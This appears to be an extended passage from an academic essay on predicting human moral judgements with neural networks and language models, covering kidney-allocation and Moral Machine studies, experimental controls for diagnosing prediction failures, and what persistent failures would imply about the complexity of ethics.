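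Some of this drift may come from the fitting, because 60 choices don't determine the weights exactly. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who applied fixed rules without exception. Models of the simulated chooser from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 79.6% for models from different sessions with the same real person. More than half of the apparent change in people's judgements could therefore be fitting error.

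Models of different people gave the same answer on 73.4% of pairs, and Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 percentage points more often than with others. The true difference is probably larger, because they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which left less fitting error than in the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

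Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small network on each person's choices, and its error rate was 16 points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can reliably predict answers that a person doesn't reliably repeat. Drift between sessions added less error. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an extended version of the paper, fits curves to the errors of networks trained on the first session alone. The fitted error rate rises by about 4 points over the next four sessions for the least steady people and 2 points for the steadiest.

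### Noise, lasting differences and changes of mind

Two answers to the same question may differ because of noise, a lasting difference between people, or a considered change of mind. Noise is variation unrelated to the case, the person's lasting views or any reason they have come across, and it tends to move answers back and forth. A lasting difference appears when two people, or two cultures, keep giving different answers. In a considered change of mind, someone encounters an argument or notices an inconsistency, and their new answer usually lasts.

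Only noise is unpredictable in principle. A model can predict lasting differences between people if it has information about them. It could also predict some changes of mind if it were given what the person had just read or heard, because people respond to arguments in partly regular ways. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which some people revised a moral judgement after meeting a strong counter-argument or a conflict with a principle they accept. A model trained only on earlier answers would miss such revisions until it received new answers.

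What counts as noise also depends on what researchers measure. If tired people reliably favoured the younger patient, a model could use measurements of tiredness to predict some answers that would otherwise look random.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third session to test whether people in their study had changed their judgements for a reason. Changes based on reasons should mostly have lasted, but people who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions were more likely to switch again. Only 16.2% of participants reported changing their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and this group accounted for 19% of the switches between the first two sessions. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch. Most of the changes therefore look like noise. However, people have little reason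 to reconsider during a week without new information, and changes of mind might account for much more of the variation over several years.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability in their study is more than random noise, because it increases with the difficulty of the choice and the number of features a person uses. These patterns let a model predict when someone will waver, but not which patient they will choose on a given day. For those choices, it can only give a probability near 50%. However, a model retrained on recent answers could follow the steadiest group's growing reliance on one feature. Keswani and colleagues can't tell from choices alone whether people in that group had worked out what mattered to them or were just tired of weighing eight features.

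### Telling a model who is answering

The repeated kidney choices show that knowing each person's usual choice could make a model more accurate on the controversial pairs, but not on the easy ones. Averaged over the three controversial pairs, always predicting the more popular patient would be right 63% of the time, while predicting each person's usual choice would be right 87% of the time. The 87% is slightly too high because the same answers were used to identify each person's usual choice and to test the prediction.

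The gain from training on a person's own choices is smaller for randomly generated patients, where many choices are easy. In Dickerson and colleagues' experiments, small networks gained about 6 percentage points from training on 20 of a person's own choices instead of everyone's, but a decision tree gained nothing. These comparisons are rough because the test sets differed, but they suggest that the benefit depends on whether the model can learn well from so few examples. Language models given the same 20 choices in a prompt gained nothing on average.

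Describing the person in general terms has helped language models even less. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, in proportions based on the forum's members. The average gap was 29 points, larger than for OpenAI's models without such descriptions. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tested whether models' answers varied more for groups of people whose own answers varied more. On Moral Machine dilemmas and political questions, the correlation was weak or negative for most models. The models may have ignored or misused the information, so these failures don't show that age, gender or politics are useless for predicting moral judgements.

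*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared several ways of telling a model which country to consider when answering questions about values. Three of the four commercially hosted models came closer to the country's real survey answers when asked how a person from that country would answer than when told to answer as that person.

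## Experiments that could tell the causes of failure apart

Suppose a network has failed to predict people's judgements of fairness, and an improved model does somewhat better but still gets many judgements wrong. If the developers changed the inputs, the network's design and the amount of data all at once, they can't tell which change helped. If they chose their changes by looking at the test results, they have partly fitted the new model to the test cases, so its score is too high. Before going on to a third model, they should change one thing at a time and test the resulting models on fresh cases, left unused until the models are final.

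At least seven causes could explain the failure, and each has an experiment that would help to expose it.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Extend the learning curve | Accuracy keeps rising as the training set grows |
| Inputs that omit what people respond to | Add the missing facts to the input | The same network does better on the same dilemmas |
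| Unsuitable architecture or training | Train other models on the same data | Another model does much better |
| Unreliable human answers | Ask the same people again | People often contradict their earlier answers |
| Test cases unlike the training cases | Hold out whole families of dilemmas | Accuracy is high on familiar families and low on new ones |
| A badly put question | Vary the wording | People's answers differ between wordings meant to be equivalent |
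| Real complexity in the judgements | Compare with a simple rule and with non-moral judgements | The network learns both of these but not the moral judgements, and no other cause explains the gap |

### One change at a time

Researchers can extend a learning curve by adding dilemmas or people, and a model may benefit from only one of these. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* varied the number of Moral Machine respondents from 4 to 128, using eight judgements from each for training and five for testing. Models that combined information from all the respondents became more accurate with more respondents, but a model that inferred each person's values from that person's answers alone did not.

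A learning curve can also level off early because the answers are noisy. In *Is your dataset big enough?*, Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2018) trained networks on simulated choices, for which they knew the formula and the amount of noise. With one formula, the curve flattened after about 3,000 choices when noise was low but after only 1,800 when it was high. They attribute this to noisier data containing less for a network to learn. A flat curve is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the best performance the noise allows.

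Barthelemy, Dumont and Carletti (2018) point out in a comparison of networks and choice models that missing inputs are easy to mistake for noise. Interviews can suggest which inputs to add. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain who should get a kidney. Six were unsure of some of their judgements and said, for example, that more information about the patients might change their decision.

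Suppose a researcher suspects that people care whether the car's owner ignored a warning about the brakes. Half the participants read dilemmas that mention an ignored warning, and the other half read the same dilemmas without it. If the ratings differ, the researcher can retrain the same network on the same dilemmas with an extra input for whether the owner ignored a warning. The researcher can also show a new group of people only the coded description that the network receives. If their average ratings match those of people who read the full text, the code probably omits nothing important.

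A model can have the right inputs but combine them badly. According to *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), existing models of how people perceive randomness achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement over guessing. Standard machine-learning methods using features based on earlier research did much better. So researchers seem to have known roughly which features mattered, but not how to combine them.

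Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, show how much the choice of model can matter. They trained a separate model for each person on kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. For 40 people with about 330 choices each, a weighted sum was 89% accurate on average and a small network was 86% accurate. Another model, which used a network to score each patient and then compared the scores, was 78% accurate. But for 15 people in a second study, which described each patient with fewer features, that same model was 90% accurate, as good as any other. A researcher who had tried only that model, and only on the first group, would have thought those people much less predictable than they were.

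Asking people the same question again shows how often they contradict themselves, but some contradictions could be slips, such as clicking on the wrong patient. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Slips therefore probably explain few of the 12% to 14% of answers to controversial pairs that departed from a person's usual choice.

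Researchers can test whether a question is badly worded by giving two groups of people different wordings that are meant to be equivalent. Suppose each group's average ratings have a reliability of 0.90. If both wordings measure the same judgement, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.90. If they correlate at only 0.63, the correlation after correcting for noise is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70, so the two groups are answering partly different questions.

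### Replacing people with a known rule

A failure is informative only if the network could have succeeded, and simulated answers can test this. The researcher keeps the dilemmas, the number of training cases and the network the same, but replaces people's answers with ones generated by a simple rule plus realistic noise. If the network can't learn the rule, its failure on the real answers is no evidence about ethics, because it would have failed even if everyone had followed that rule.

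A calculation shows how easily this can happen with forty-two cases. Suppose each case has ten inputs and one answer, and the true rule is a weighted sum of the inputs. The rule accounts for 30% of the variance in the answers and noise for 70%. A researcher fits a weighted sum, which is exactly the right kind of model. If the inputs are normally distributed, the average squared difference between the fitted rule and the true one, as a share of the total variance, is

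noise × inputs / (cases − inputs − 1) = 0.7 × 10 / 31 = 0.23

Always predicting the average answer would give an error of 0.30, so the fitted rule captures only about a quarter of what is predictable. With 420 cases it would capture 94%. With 42 cases and 30 inputs, the error is 1.9, far worse than always predicting the average. Penalising large weights would help, but the task is harder for a network that has to learn the form of the rule as well as its weights.

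The simulated answers must be as noisy as people's. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the researcher should add noise to each simulated rating, with a variance 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times that of the rule's own values. For yes/no answers, the researcher can turn the rule's score into a probability with the formula used in choice models. The simulated answers will then vary most when the options are nearly tied, as people's kidney choices do.

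Too little noise makes the control too easy. Psychologists use a similar check called parameter recovery. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) describes it as testing whether a measure derived from a fitted model matches the value that generated the data. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) ran such a check and found that its method recovered moderate learning rates well when there was little noise, but gave biased estimates when there was more.

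Researchers can make simulated answers more realistic by generating them with a model fitted to real ones. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) adjusted several networks to fit 4.5 million human judgements about which of three items was the odd one out. It then used each network to generate artificial answers and tested whether a comparison of freshly fitted models would identify the network that had produced them. Researchers could do the same for fairness, using a simple formula fitted to people's ratings.

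Alwosheel and colleagues found that a network can need many cases to learn even an easy rule. In their simplest experiment, a simulated person chose among three options by adding up two weighted attributes, with some noise. A network with 43 weights needed 2,000 to 2,200 choices before its learning curve was almost flat. They recommend at least 50 training cases per weight. For the Moral Machine network, with about 3,500 weights, that would be 175,000 decisions, which is consistent with a learning curve that levelled off above 100,000. By the same guideline, 42 cases would be too few for even one weight. But this is a cautious guideline for getting nearly the best possible performance. The small networks trained on 20 kidney choices per person had far fewer cases per weight than it recommends and still predicted well, so a researcher should run the control instead of relying on the guideline.

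Cousins and colleagues came close to running this control on moral choices. They simulated five people who chose between kidney patients by simple rules taken from interviews. One rule gives a patient one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having any dependents and having waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points. A patient with a one-point lead is chosen only 84% of the time, and tied patients are equally likely to be chosen, so no model could predict this simulated person's choices perfectly. Another rule picks the patient who is better on more features.

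Their small network was 87% accurate on the simulated people, and 89% and 86% accurate on the two groups of real people. It trained on 700 choices from each simulated person but, on average, fewer than 300 from each real person. The comparison is rough because the noise in the simulated choices did not match the noise in people's. Four of the simulated people chose at random only when their rule produced a tie. Still, real people's kidney choices did not appear harder to learn than simple rules.

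The simulated chooser that Boerstler and colleagues used to measure fitting error had the advantage of judging exactly the same pairs as each participant, so the two sets of answers differed only in who or what produced them. It always favoured the patient who had waited longer, then the one with more elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. But its answers contained no noise, so they were probably easier to learn than those of a person who followed the same list and sometimes wavered.

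If a network recovers an easy rule, researchers can repeat the control with harder ones. They might start with a weighted sum, then make obeying the law count only for adults, then add more exceptions like that. If the network recovers a rule with twenty exceptions but can't predict people's judgements from the same number of cases, too few examples is a less likely explanation for the failure, unless people's judgements are more complicated than that rule.

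### Asking the same people about something else

A network might recover a simple rule and still fail on fairness because people are hard to predict on any subject. To test this, the same people should also make a non-moral judgement, such as rating how likely the passengers in the same crash dilemmas are to be injured, using the same scale. Carelessness and habits in using the scale would then affect both sets of ratings, and the network would receive the same inputs for both. To stop one judgement from influencing the other, people should give the two sets of ratings on different days, and half of them should rate injury first.

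The two sets of ratings also need to be equally reliable, or their ceilings will differ. Suppose single ratings have a reliability of 0.30 for fairness and 0.45 for risk. Averaging 20 fairness ratings or ten risk ratings then gives a reliability of about 0.90. The researcher can therefore use all 20 fairness ratings and a random ten of the 20 risk ratings.

If the network predicts risk and fairness judgements equally badly, the failure is not specific to ethics. If it predicts risk well and fairness badly, the cause could still be a missing input. For example, a description might give the car's speed, which matters a great deal for risk, but omit who caused the danger, which matters more for fairness.

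Moral judgements should be compared with more than one non-moral subject, because such subjects differ greatly in how predictable they are. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) measured how much of the predictable variation in people's choices a formula could explain, using neural networks to estimate the maximum. The formula explained nearly all of it for lotteries and delayed payments, but only 70% for options with several attributes. Judgements about randomness were even harder to predict. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* reports that always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.25, and that even a lookup table reduced this only to 0.243. Fairness might therefore look complex compared with lotteries but simple compared with randomness. For kidney dilemmas, a better comparison would be a choice with a similar structure, such as two flats that differ in rent, size and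 distance from work.

The experiments on crashes, kidneys and pirates' treasure didn't compare predictions of moral judgements with predictions of the same people's judgements about other things, so their error rates can't show whether moral judgements are harder to predict.

### A worked design

The numbers in this design are illustrative. Each dilemma is a written description of a crash, and people rate how fair each outcome is. The dilemmas are grouped into families. In one family an animal is in danger, in another the driver caused the danger, and in another someone has made a promise.

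| Part of the design | Value |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 2,400, in 12 families of 200 |
| People | 800, each rating 60 dilemmas |
| Raters per dilemma | 20 |
| Reliability of single and averaged ratings | 0.30 and 0.90 |
| Ceiling on correlation | 0.95 |
| Training sizes | 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 dilemmas |
| Test dilemmas | 400 from familiar families and 400 from new ones |
| Success | Correlation of at least 0.85 on familiar families |
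| Failure | Correlation of at most 0.70 on familiar families, with a gain of less than 0.02 from the last doubling of the training set |

The same people rate the risk in their 60 dilemmas on another day. A week later, they rate ten of the dilemmas again for fairness and ten for risk. That makes 140 ratings per person and 112,000 in all. The researchers should recruit more than 800 people because some will drop out. Only 29 of the 82 people in Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment answered everything, although that experiment had ten sessions.

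Each network trains on ten of the twelve families. The researchers repeat this with a different pair left out each time, until every family has been left out once, so the result doesn't depend on which pair they chose. They should estimate the ceiling on the correlation separately for each pair, because the same amount of noise lowers it more when people rate the dilemmas in a family similarly.

The researchers compare the network with two baselines, one using only the number of deaths and the other a weighted sum of all the inputs. At each training size they train ten copies of the network, each with different starting weights and a different random selection of dilemmas. They also train a method that combines many decision trees. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths note in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that such methods can work with a few hundred choices, whereas neural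 networks typically need thousands. If the weighted sum or the trees score 0.85 and the network scores 0.65, the judgements are learnable and the failure comes from the network.

A network with well-scaled predictions explains 81% of the predictable variance in the average ratings if its correlation with them is 0.85, and 55% if it is 0.70. A test with 400 dilemmas is enough to distinguish the two, because 95% of scores will fall between about 0.82 and 0.88 if the true correlation is 0.85, and between 0.65 and 0.75 if it is 0.70. Any result that meets neither threshold is inconclusive.

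The researchers should publish the thresholds before collecting data, so that nobody can change them afterwards. Agrawal and colleagues did something similar for their three Moral Machine effects, and recruited enough participants to give each test a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

The 1,600 training dilemmas may not be enough. Their 32,000 ratings would support 640 weights at 50 ratings per weight, but only 32 if each dilemma counts once. Reichman and colleagues describe the best balance between more cases and more answers per case as an open problem. The simple-rule control avoids this problem by testing the network on the same dilemmas, with 20 simulated ratings of each. The researchers should interpret a failure on fairness only if the network scores at least 0.85 on the rule.

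The table gives four invented sets of correlations and the most likely explanation of each.

| Simple rule | Risk | Fairness, familiar families | Fairness, new families | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Too few cases or an unsuitable network |
| 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 | A general difficulty in predicting people from these descriptions |
| 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Missing inputs, an unclear question or complex judgements of fairness |
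| 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 | Test cases unlike the training cases |

If the network learns the rule and the risk ratings but not the fairness ratings, the researchers need further tests. They could have 100 new people rate 300 of the dilemmas with a different wording, again with 20 ratings per dilemma. They could also add inputs and check whether people who see only the coded descriptions give the same ratings as before. If neither test explains the gap, they should collect several times as many dilemmas. If the judgements are complex, the learning curve would start rising again and flexible models would outperform the weighted sum by a wider margin.

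Reichman and colleagues also discuss saving money by choosing new cases that would be most useful for training the model, such as those where its predictions are least certain. They warn that this produces an unrepresentative sample. The researchers could collect some training dilemmas this way, but should choose the test dilemmas at random.

### Special problems of language models

A language model's training text may contain test dilemmas, and sometimes also a paper or web page reporting how people answered them. Either can raise the model's score without giving it any ability to judge new cases.

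The safest way to test for memorization is to write new dilemmas after the model's training has ended and keep them off the internet. Researchers should mix them with published dilemmas of the same kinds and have the same people rate both. Suppose the ceiling is 0.95 for both sets. If the model scores 0.92 on the published dilemmas and 0.90 on the new ones, having seen the published ones probably helped it little. If its score on the new ones is instead 0.60, memorization is the most likely explanation.

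A new dilemma can still closely resemble an old one, so researchers should also vary the wording in two ways. One version reverses the meaning by changing a few words, as in the test by Schröder and colleagues. The other keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. People will probably change their ratings only for the first version, whereas a model that relies on familiar phrases may change its ratings only for the second.

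The same test is worth running on non-moral questions, because weaknesses of this kind are not specific to ethics. Schröder and colleagues describe research in which some language models did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard tests of working out what another person believes. But when researchers made small changes to the stories in the tests, such as making a container transparent so that anyone could see inside, the models ignored the changes and gave absurd answers.

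The simple-rule control can show whether fine-tuning works. After training on people's answers to the pirate questions, Phi-4 accepted every share in two of the five versions. Researchers could repeat the training with the same questions but replace people's answers with those of a rule, such as "accept any share worth at least 22% of the total", with realistic noise added. If the model still accepted every share, the training method or the amount of data would be the cause. If it learned the cut-off, researchers would next study how people's answers differ from the rule's.

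A language model may also be able to predict a verdict but decline to give it. Developers train many models to avoid certain statements, and a model may refuse to choose which of two people should die. Suppose a model refuses to answer 100 of 400 dilemmas and matches the majority in 240 of the other 300. Counting refusals as errors gives an accuracy of 60%, which doesn't separate refusals from wrong predictions. Leaving them out gives 80%, which overstates the model's ability if it refused the most controversial dilemmas. Researchers should report the number of refusals and calculate the baseline and the ceiling for the 300 dilemmas that the model answered.

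Changing the request can show whether a model fails because it refuses to answer or because it can't predict people's judgements. A model that refuses to choose who should die may still estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. If the developers have released a version from before the model was trained to refuse such questions, researchers can compare the two. They can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" instead of relying on its written answer. Another test is to ask a harmless question in the same format, such as which of two bridges a town should close. If the model answers it, its refusals are due to the subject and not the form of the question.

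Dickerson and colleagues found the opposite problem in their kidney experiments, where models often chose a patient when people flipped a coin, even after fine-tuning. They suggest training models to match the distribution of people's choices instead of a single answer. That would also make the test clearer, because researchers can check a predicted 50/50 split against people's choices but can't do this with a refusal to answer.

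## What a persistent failure would say about human ethics

Suppose researchers run the fairness experiment, and working controls reveal no fault in the network, the inputs, the wording or the reliability of people's ratings. Yet the network's fairness predictions correlate at only 0.65 with people's average ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. Other kinds of model do no better, even with 16,000 training dilemmas instead of 1,600. Pijkeren's second explanation, that the human ability to judge morally is very complex, would then look much more plausible. But "complex" can mean several things, and this result would support some of them better than others.

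### Six meanings of "complex"

The table gives an invented rule of fairness for each meaning.

| Meaning | A rule that is complex in this sense |
|---|---|
| Many considerations | Add up points for 300 separate features of the case |
| Strong interactions | A promise counts only if the person made it freely, knew the risks and can keep it without hurting anyone |
| A long shortest description | Follow a list of 5,000 exceptions that have nothing in common |
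| A need for many examples | Any rule that a learner can find only after seeing a million cases |
| Heavy computation | A division is fair only if no other possible division is more equal |
| No pattern | Toss a coin for each new case |

A rule can be simple to state but take a lot of computation to follow. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. If you take every ingredient that tastes good by itself, a bar with 1,000 ingredients requires only 1,000 decisions. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can each be delicious and still taste terrible together, so to be sure of finding the best salad, you would have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 2^30 − 1 salads, just over a billion, and imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years.

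The failure would be poor evidence that people merely weigh many considerations. If 300 features each made a case fairer or less fair by a fixed amount, a weighted sum fitted to 16,000 dilemmas would capture more than 99% of the predictable variance, according to the same formula used to show that forty-two cases were too few.

Interactions are a more likely cause because there can be so many of them. Forty yes/no features form 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four. If only single features and pairs mattered, a formula with a weight for each would capture about 99% of what is predictable. If groups of three mattered too, the formula would need 10,700 weights and would capture only about 78%. With groups of four, it would have more weights than there are dilemmas. When only a few of these combinations matter, a method that searches for them can succeed with much less data.

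A rule can be short and still hard to learn. Suppose a division is fair whenever an odd number of certain features are present, and the network has to discover which of forty features count. There are about 1.1 trillion such rules, but each can be stated in a line. A guess that is wrong about a single feature gives the right answer in exactly half of all possible cases, the same as chance, so the network's accuracy doesn't show that it is close. *Provable limitations of deep learning* uses rules of this kind, called parities, as its main example of what standard training fails to learn. Yet someone who knew the form of the rule could treat each case as an equation and almost always find the right features from fifty random cases, if the answers contained no noise.

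The number of examples a learner needs also depends on what it already knows. Delphi, which started from a language model, did well after relatively few moral examples. A rule about promises and blame might be very long when written in terms of forty-two numbers, but short for a learner that already has the concepts of promise and blame.

Heavy computation is a less likely explanation. Stenseke examines what moral theories require people or machines to work out, and finds that most of these problems are intractable, meaning that the number of steps grows too fast as the problem gets larger. But judging one act is usually easier than finding the best one. People in the kidney experiments took only seconds over a controversial pair, so a brain can produce such judgements quickly. People may also use shortcuts. Nobody checks all 34,105 ways to sort ten pieces of treasure into four bundles before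 accepting a share, but a simple cut-off fits people's answers fairly well.

The result would be strong evidence that people's judgements follow some pattern. If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.90, two groups of people new to the dilemmas will largely agree about which outcomes are fairer. They could not do that if their verdicts had nothing to do with the descriptions. Their judgements must therefore depend on something in the cases, though they might still follow no principle that anyone could state, as particularists suggest.

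A persistent failure would best support the conclusions that the factors in human moral judgements interact strongly and that learning to predict these judgements takes more examples than the researchers had. It would be weaker evidence that human ethics has no short description, because networks can also fail to learn short rules.

### How much one failure should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should shift a belief. Let "simple" mean that a formula with at most fifty weights could predict nearly everything predictable about people's judgements, and "complex" mean that no such formula could. After a failure,

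P(complex | failure) = P(complex) × P(failure | complex) / [P(complex) × P(failure | complex) + P(simple) × P(failure | simple)]

Suppose we start out thinking that people's judgements are equally likely to be simple or complex. A network with forty-two training cases will probably fail either way, say with probability 0.90 if the judgements are simple and 0.98 if they are complex. After a failure, the probability that they are complex is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.45), or 52%, so we have learned almost nothing. In a well-controlled experiment, the network might fail with probability 0.05 if the judgements are simple and 0.70 if they are complex. A failure would then raise the probability of complexity to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.025), or 93%.

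| Experiment | P(failure), simple | P(failure), complex | Belief in complexity after failure | Belief in complexity after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.98 | 52% | 17% |
| Well controlled | 0.05 | 0.70 | 93% | 24% |
| Well controlled, with a 20% chance of a hidden flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 | 76% | 24% |

The last row allows for an unnoticed flaw that would make any network fail. A 20% chance of such a flaw lowers the belief in complexity after a failure from 93% to 76%. It does not change the belief after a success, because an experiment with this flaw never succeeds. Other flaws can produce false successes, for example if a language model's training text included the test answers. Allowing for those flaws would make a success weaker evidence.

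Ten independent failures in weak experiments would raise the belief from 50% to only 70%. If all ten networks had too few examples, their failures would not be independent, and the tenth would add very little evidence to the first.

The starting belief matters too. Someone who gave complexity only a 10% chance would raise this to 61% after a failure in the well-controlled experiment, so people who started with very different beliefs could still disagree.

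Researchers can estimate the 0.05 by repeating the simple-rule control with many different rules and counting the failures. The 0.70 is harder to estimate because judgements can be complex in many ways. A network might handle a hundred exceptions well but interactions among six features badly, so the estimate depends on which complex rules the researchers try.

### Why a success shows more than a failure

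A network that predicts people's judgements is a description of them, so the shortest description can be no longer than the network. The largest choice model that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data had about 210 weights. At 32 bits per weight, that is about 840 bytes, the length of a long paragraph. With a little more for the formula and the definitions of the features, those weights predict players' choices with 76.8% accuracy, when no model could exceed 80.4%. Similarly, a learner needs no more examples than the network was trained on, and the predictions require no more computation than the network uses. These limits apply only to the kind of dilemma tested and the accuracy achieved.

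A failure to predict moral judgements does not set a lower limit on how complex they are. A new method may work where earlier ones failed, as happened with gambling choices. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out the length of the shortest description for every possible set of data. Finding a short description sets an upper limit on that length, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

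Research on how children learn language has a similar asymmetry. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, discuss experiments that withhold from a network something children supposedly need, such as examples of a certain kind of sentence. If the network learns the grammar anyway and has no other advantage over a child, a child could probably manage without those examples too. If the network fails, the result applies to children only if the network had every advantage that a child has. That is much harder to arrange, because children also see and handle things, talk with adults and find out what happens when they act.

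People who judge a crash dilemma have similar advantages over a network. They know what it is like to be hurt, blamed or let down by a friend, and they may use this knowledge when they decide what is fair. A network without that background could fail to predict their judgements even if the judgements are fairly simple for anyone who has it. If such a network succeeded, that would show that accurate prediction doesn't require the experience.

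Even a success can't show how people acquire their sense of fairness. Warstadt and Bowman point out that something may be innate in people even if a learner could do without it. When they wrote, the leading language models had also trained on about a thousand times as much language as a child receives. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the success of such models challenges the claim that no learner could master grammar without innate knowledge of it, but does not directly contradict claims about how children learn. Likewise, a network that learned to predict fairness judgements from ten million examples would show that the pattern is learnable, but a child might still rely on something innate to learn it from far fewer.

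### From networks to minds

Failing at a task doesn't always mean lacking the relevant knowledge. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) takes from psychology the distinction between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly.

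Firestone recommends giving people and machines comparable limits before interpreting a difference between them. For example, image-recognition networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they give some patterns of visual noise labels that seem bizarre, such as "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from the same list, people tended to choose the network's label more often than chance would predict. A network that has to call every division "fair" or "unfair" might look similarly odd next to people who can answer "it depends". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that extra demands in a task can hide what a model is able to do. This may be why GPT-4o had trouble constructing an equal division but often chose one from a menu.

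Some failures persist even when the comparison is fair. Researchers in the 1970s taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case chimpanzees could learn a language but lacked the vocal tract for speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone's example for machines is nine image-recognition networks trained by Kim and colleagues, which easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance at telling whether they were the same. Neither the choice of labels nor the limits of human eyesight could explain this failure, so Firestone regards it as a deep difference between these networks and people.

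A deep failure, like that of those nine networks on sameness, can reflect a limit of the learner even when the task is simple by most of the six meanings. That limit may not even apply to all similar learners. Kim and colleagues blamed a fundamental weakness of feedforward networks, which send signals only from input to output. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later concluded from their own work on visual reasoning that, contrary to earlier suggestions, feedback might not be necessary.

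Researchers can also easily overrate the people in such comparisons. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. A researcher would make this mistake by expecting a network to be perfectly consistent in controversial cases involving kidney patients, because people sometimes depart from their own usual answers.

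Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that a neural network whose output matches people's behaviour doesn't necessarily work as people do. A model that works as people do should match their behaviour, but the reverse inference, though common, is invalid. They compare two clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. You couldn't learn how one works by opening the other, even though you can read the time from either.

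On the Moral Machine data, a neural network and a choice model with far fewer weights were equally accurate. They make their predictions in different ways, so we can't tell from their accuracy which of them, if either, resembles the way players make their judgements.

Guest and Martin also accuse researchers of treating failures more leniently than successes. Researchers say that a network works like a brain when it matches human data, but tend to say that it needs some modification when it mistakes a slightly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon. If a model that worked as people do would match their fairness ratings, then a trained network's failure to match them shows that this network doesn't work as people do. It doesn't rule out any other model, simple or complex.

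Other researchers think networks can teach us more than this. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that the success of deep learning has lessons for human learning at a functional level, which leaves open whether brains and networks have the same machinery. It also points out that the successes came from particular kinds of many-layered network, trained in particular ways. By the same reasoning, if one kind of network failed, it would not follow that networks in general would fail.

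A defender of networks can also reply that scientists rarely need a logically valid proof, because a good match can make a hypothesis more probable. Suppose a model that works as people do has a 90% chance of matching their answers, and one that works differently has a 60% chance. Starting from even odds, a match raises the probability that the model works as people do to only 60%. If the test also required the model to be uncertain about the same cases as people and make the same mistakes, a model that works differently might have only a 10% chance of passing, and a match would then raise the probability to 90%. Guest and Martin respond that probabilistic arguments also depend on getting the relationship between model and mind the right way round. They are right, but this calculation does so, because it starts from the probability of a match given each mechanism. The strength of the evidence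 for a shared mechanism therefore depends on how hard the test is for a model that works differently, and accuracy on ordinary cases is usually an easy test.

### Complex judgements and moral truth

People's judgements about a subject can be much more complicated than the subject itself. Even the best theory that Fudenberg and colleagues tested did poorly at predicting how people invent random sequences of coin flips, although the truth about a fair coin is simply that every sequence of eight flips has a probability of 1 in 256. People's judgements of fairness might also be hard to predict even if the truth about fairness were simple.

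Moral realists could interpret the failure in different ways. One might hold that an act is right if it produces the most happiness, and that people's judgements look complicated because habit, self-interest and loyalty distort them. Another might hold that people are fairly good at detecting moral facts, so complex judgements are some evidence of complex facts. But evidence that people are reliable would have to come from somewhere other than the network.

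A moral principle can also be short but very hard to apply. Someone who faces thirty yes/no decisions in a row has more than a billion possible plans, and the results of each may depend on chance and on what other people do. Stenseke concludes from problems like this that perfect moral machines are impossible, but concentrates on exact solutions and notes that programs can often find approximate ones in a reasonable time. If people also rely on approximations, their judgements could come from an untidy mixture of shortcuts even if a single short principle were true.

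Anti-realists have less reason to look for a truth behind the judgements. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) describes several anti-realist views. Emotivists think that "that's unfair" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false, so for them a failure would show only that these feelings are hard to predict. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, so for them a failure would suggest that people have an intricate set of mistaken beliefs. Only someone who thinks that morality consists of a community's conventions could infer a complex morality directly from complex judgements, and only where the community agrees.

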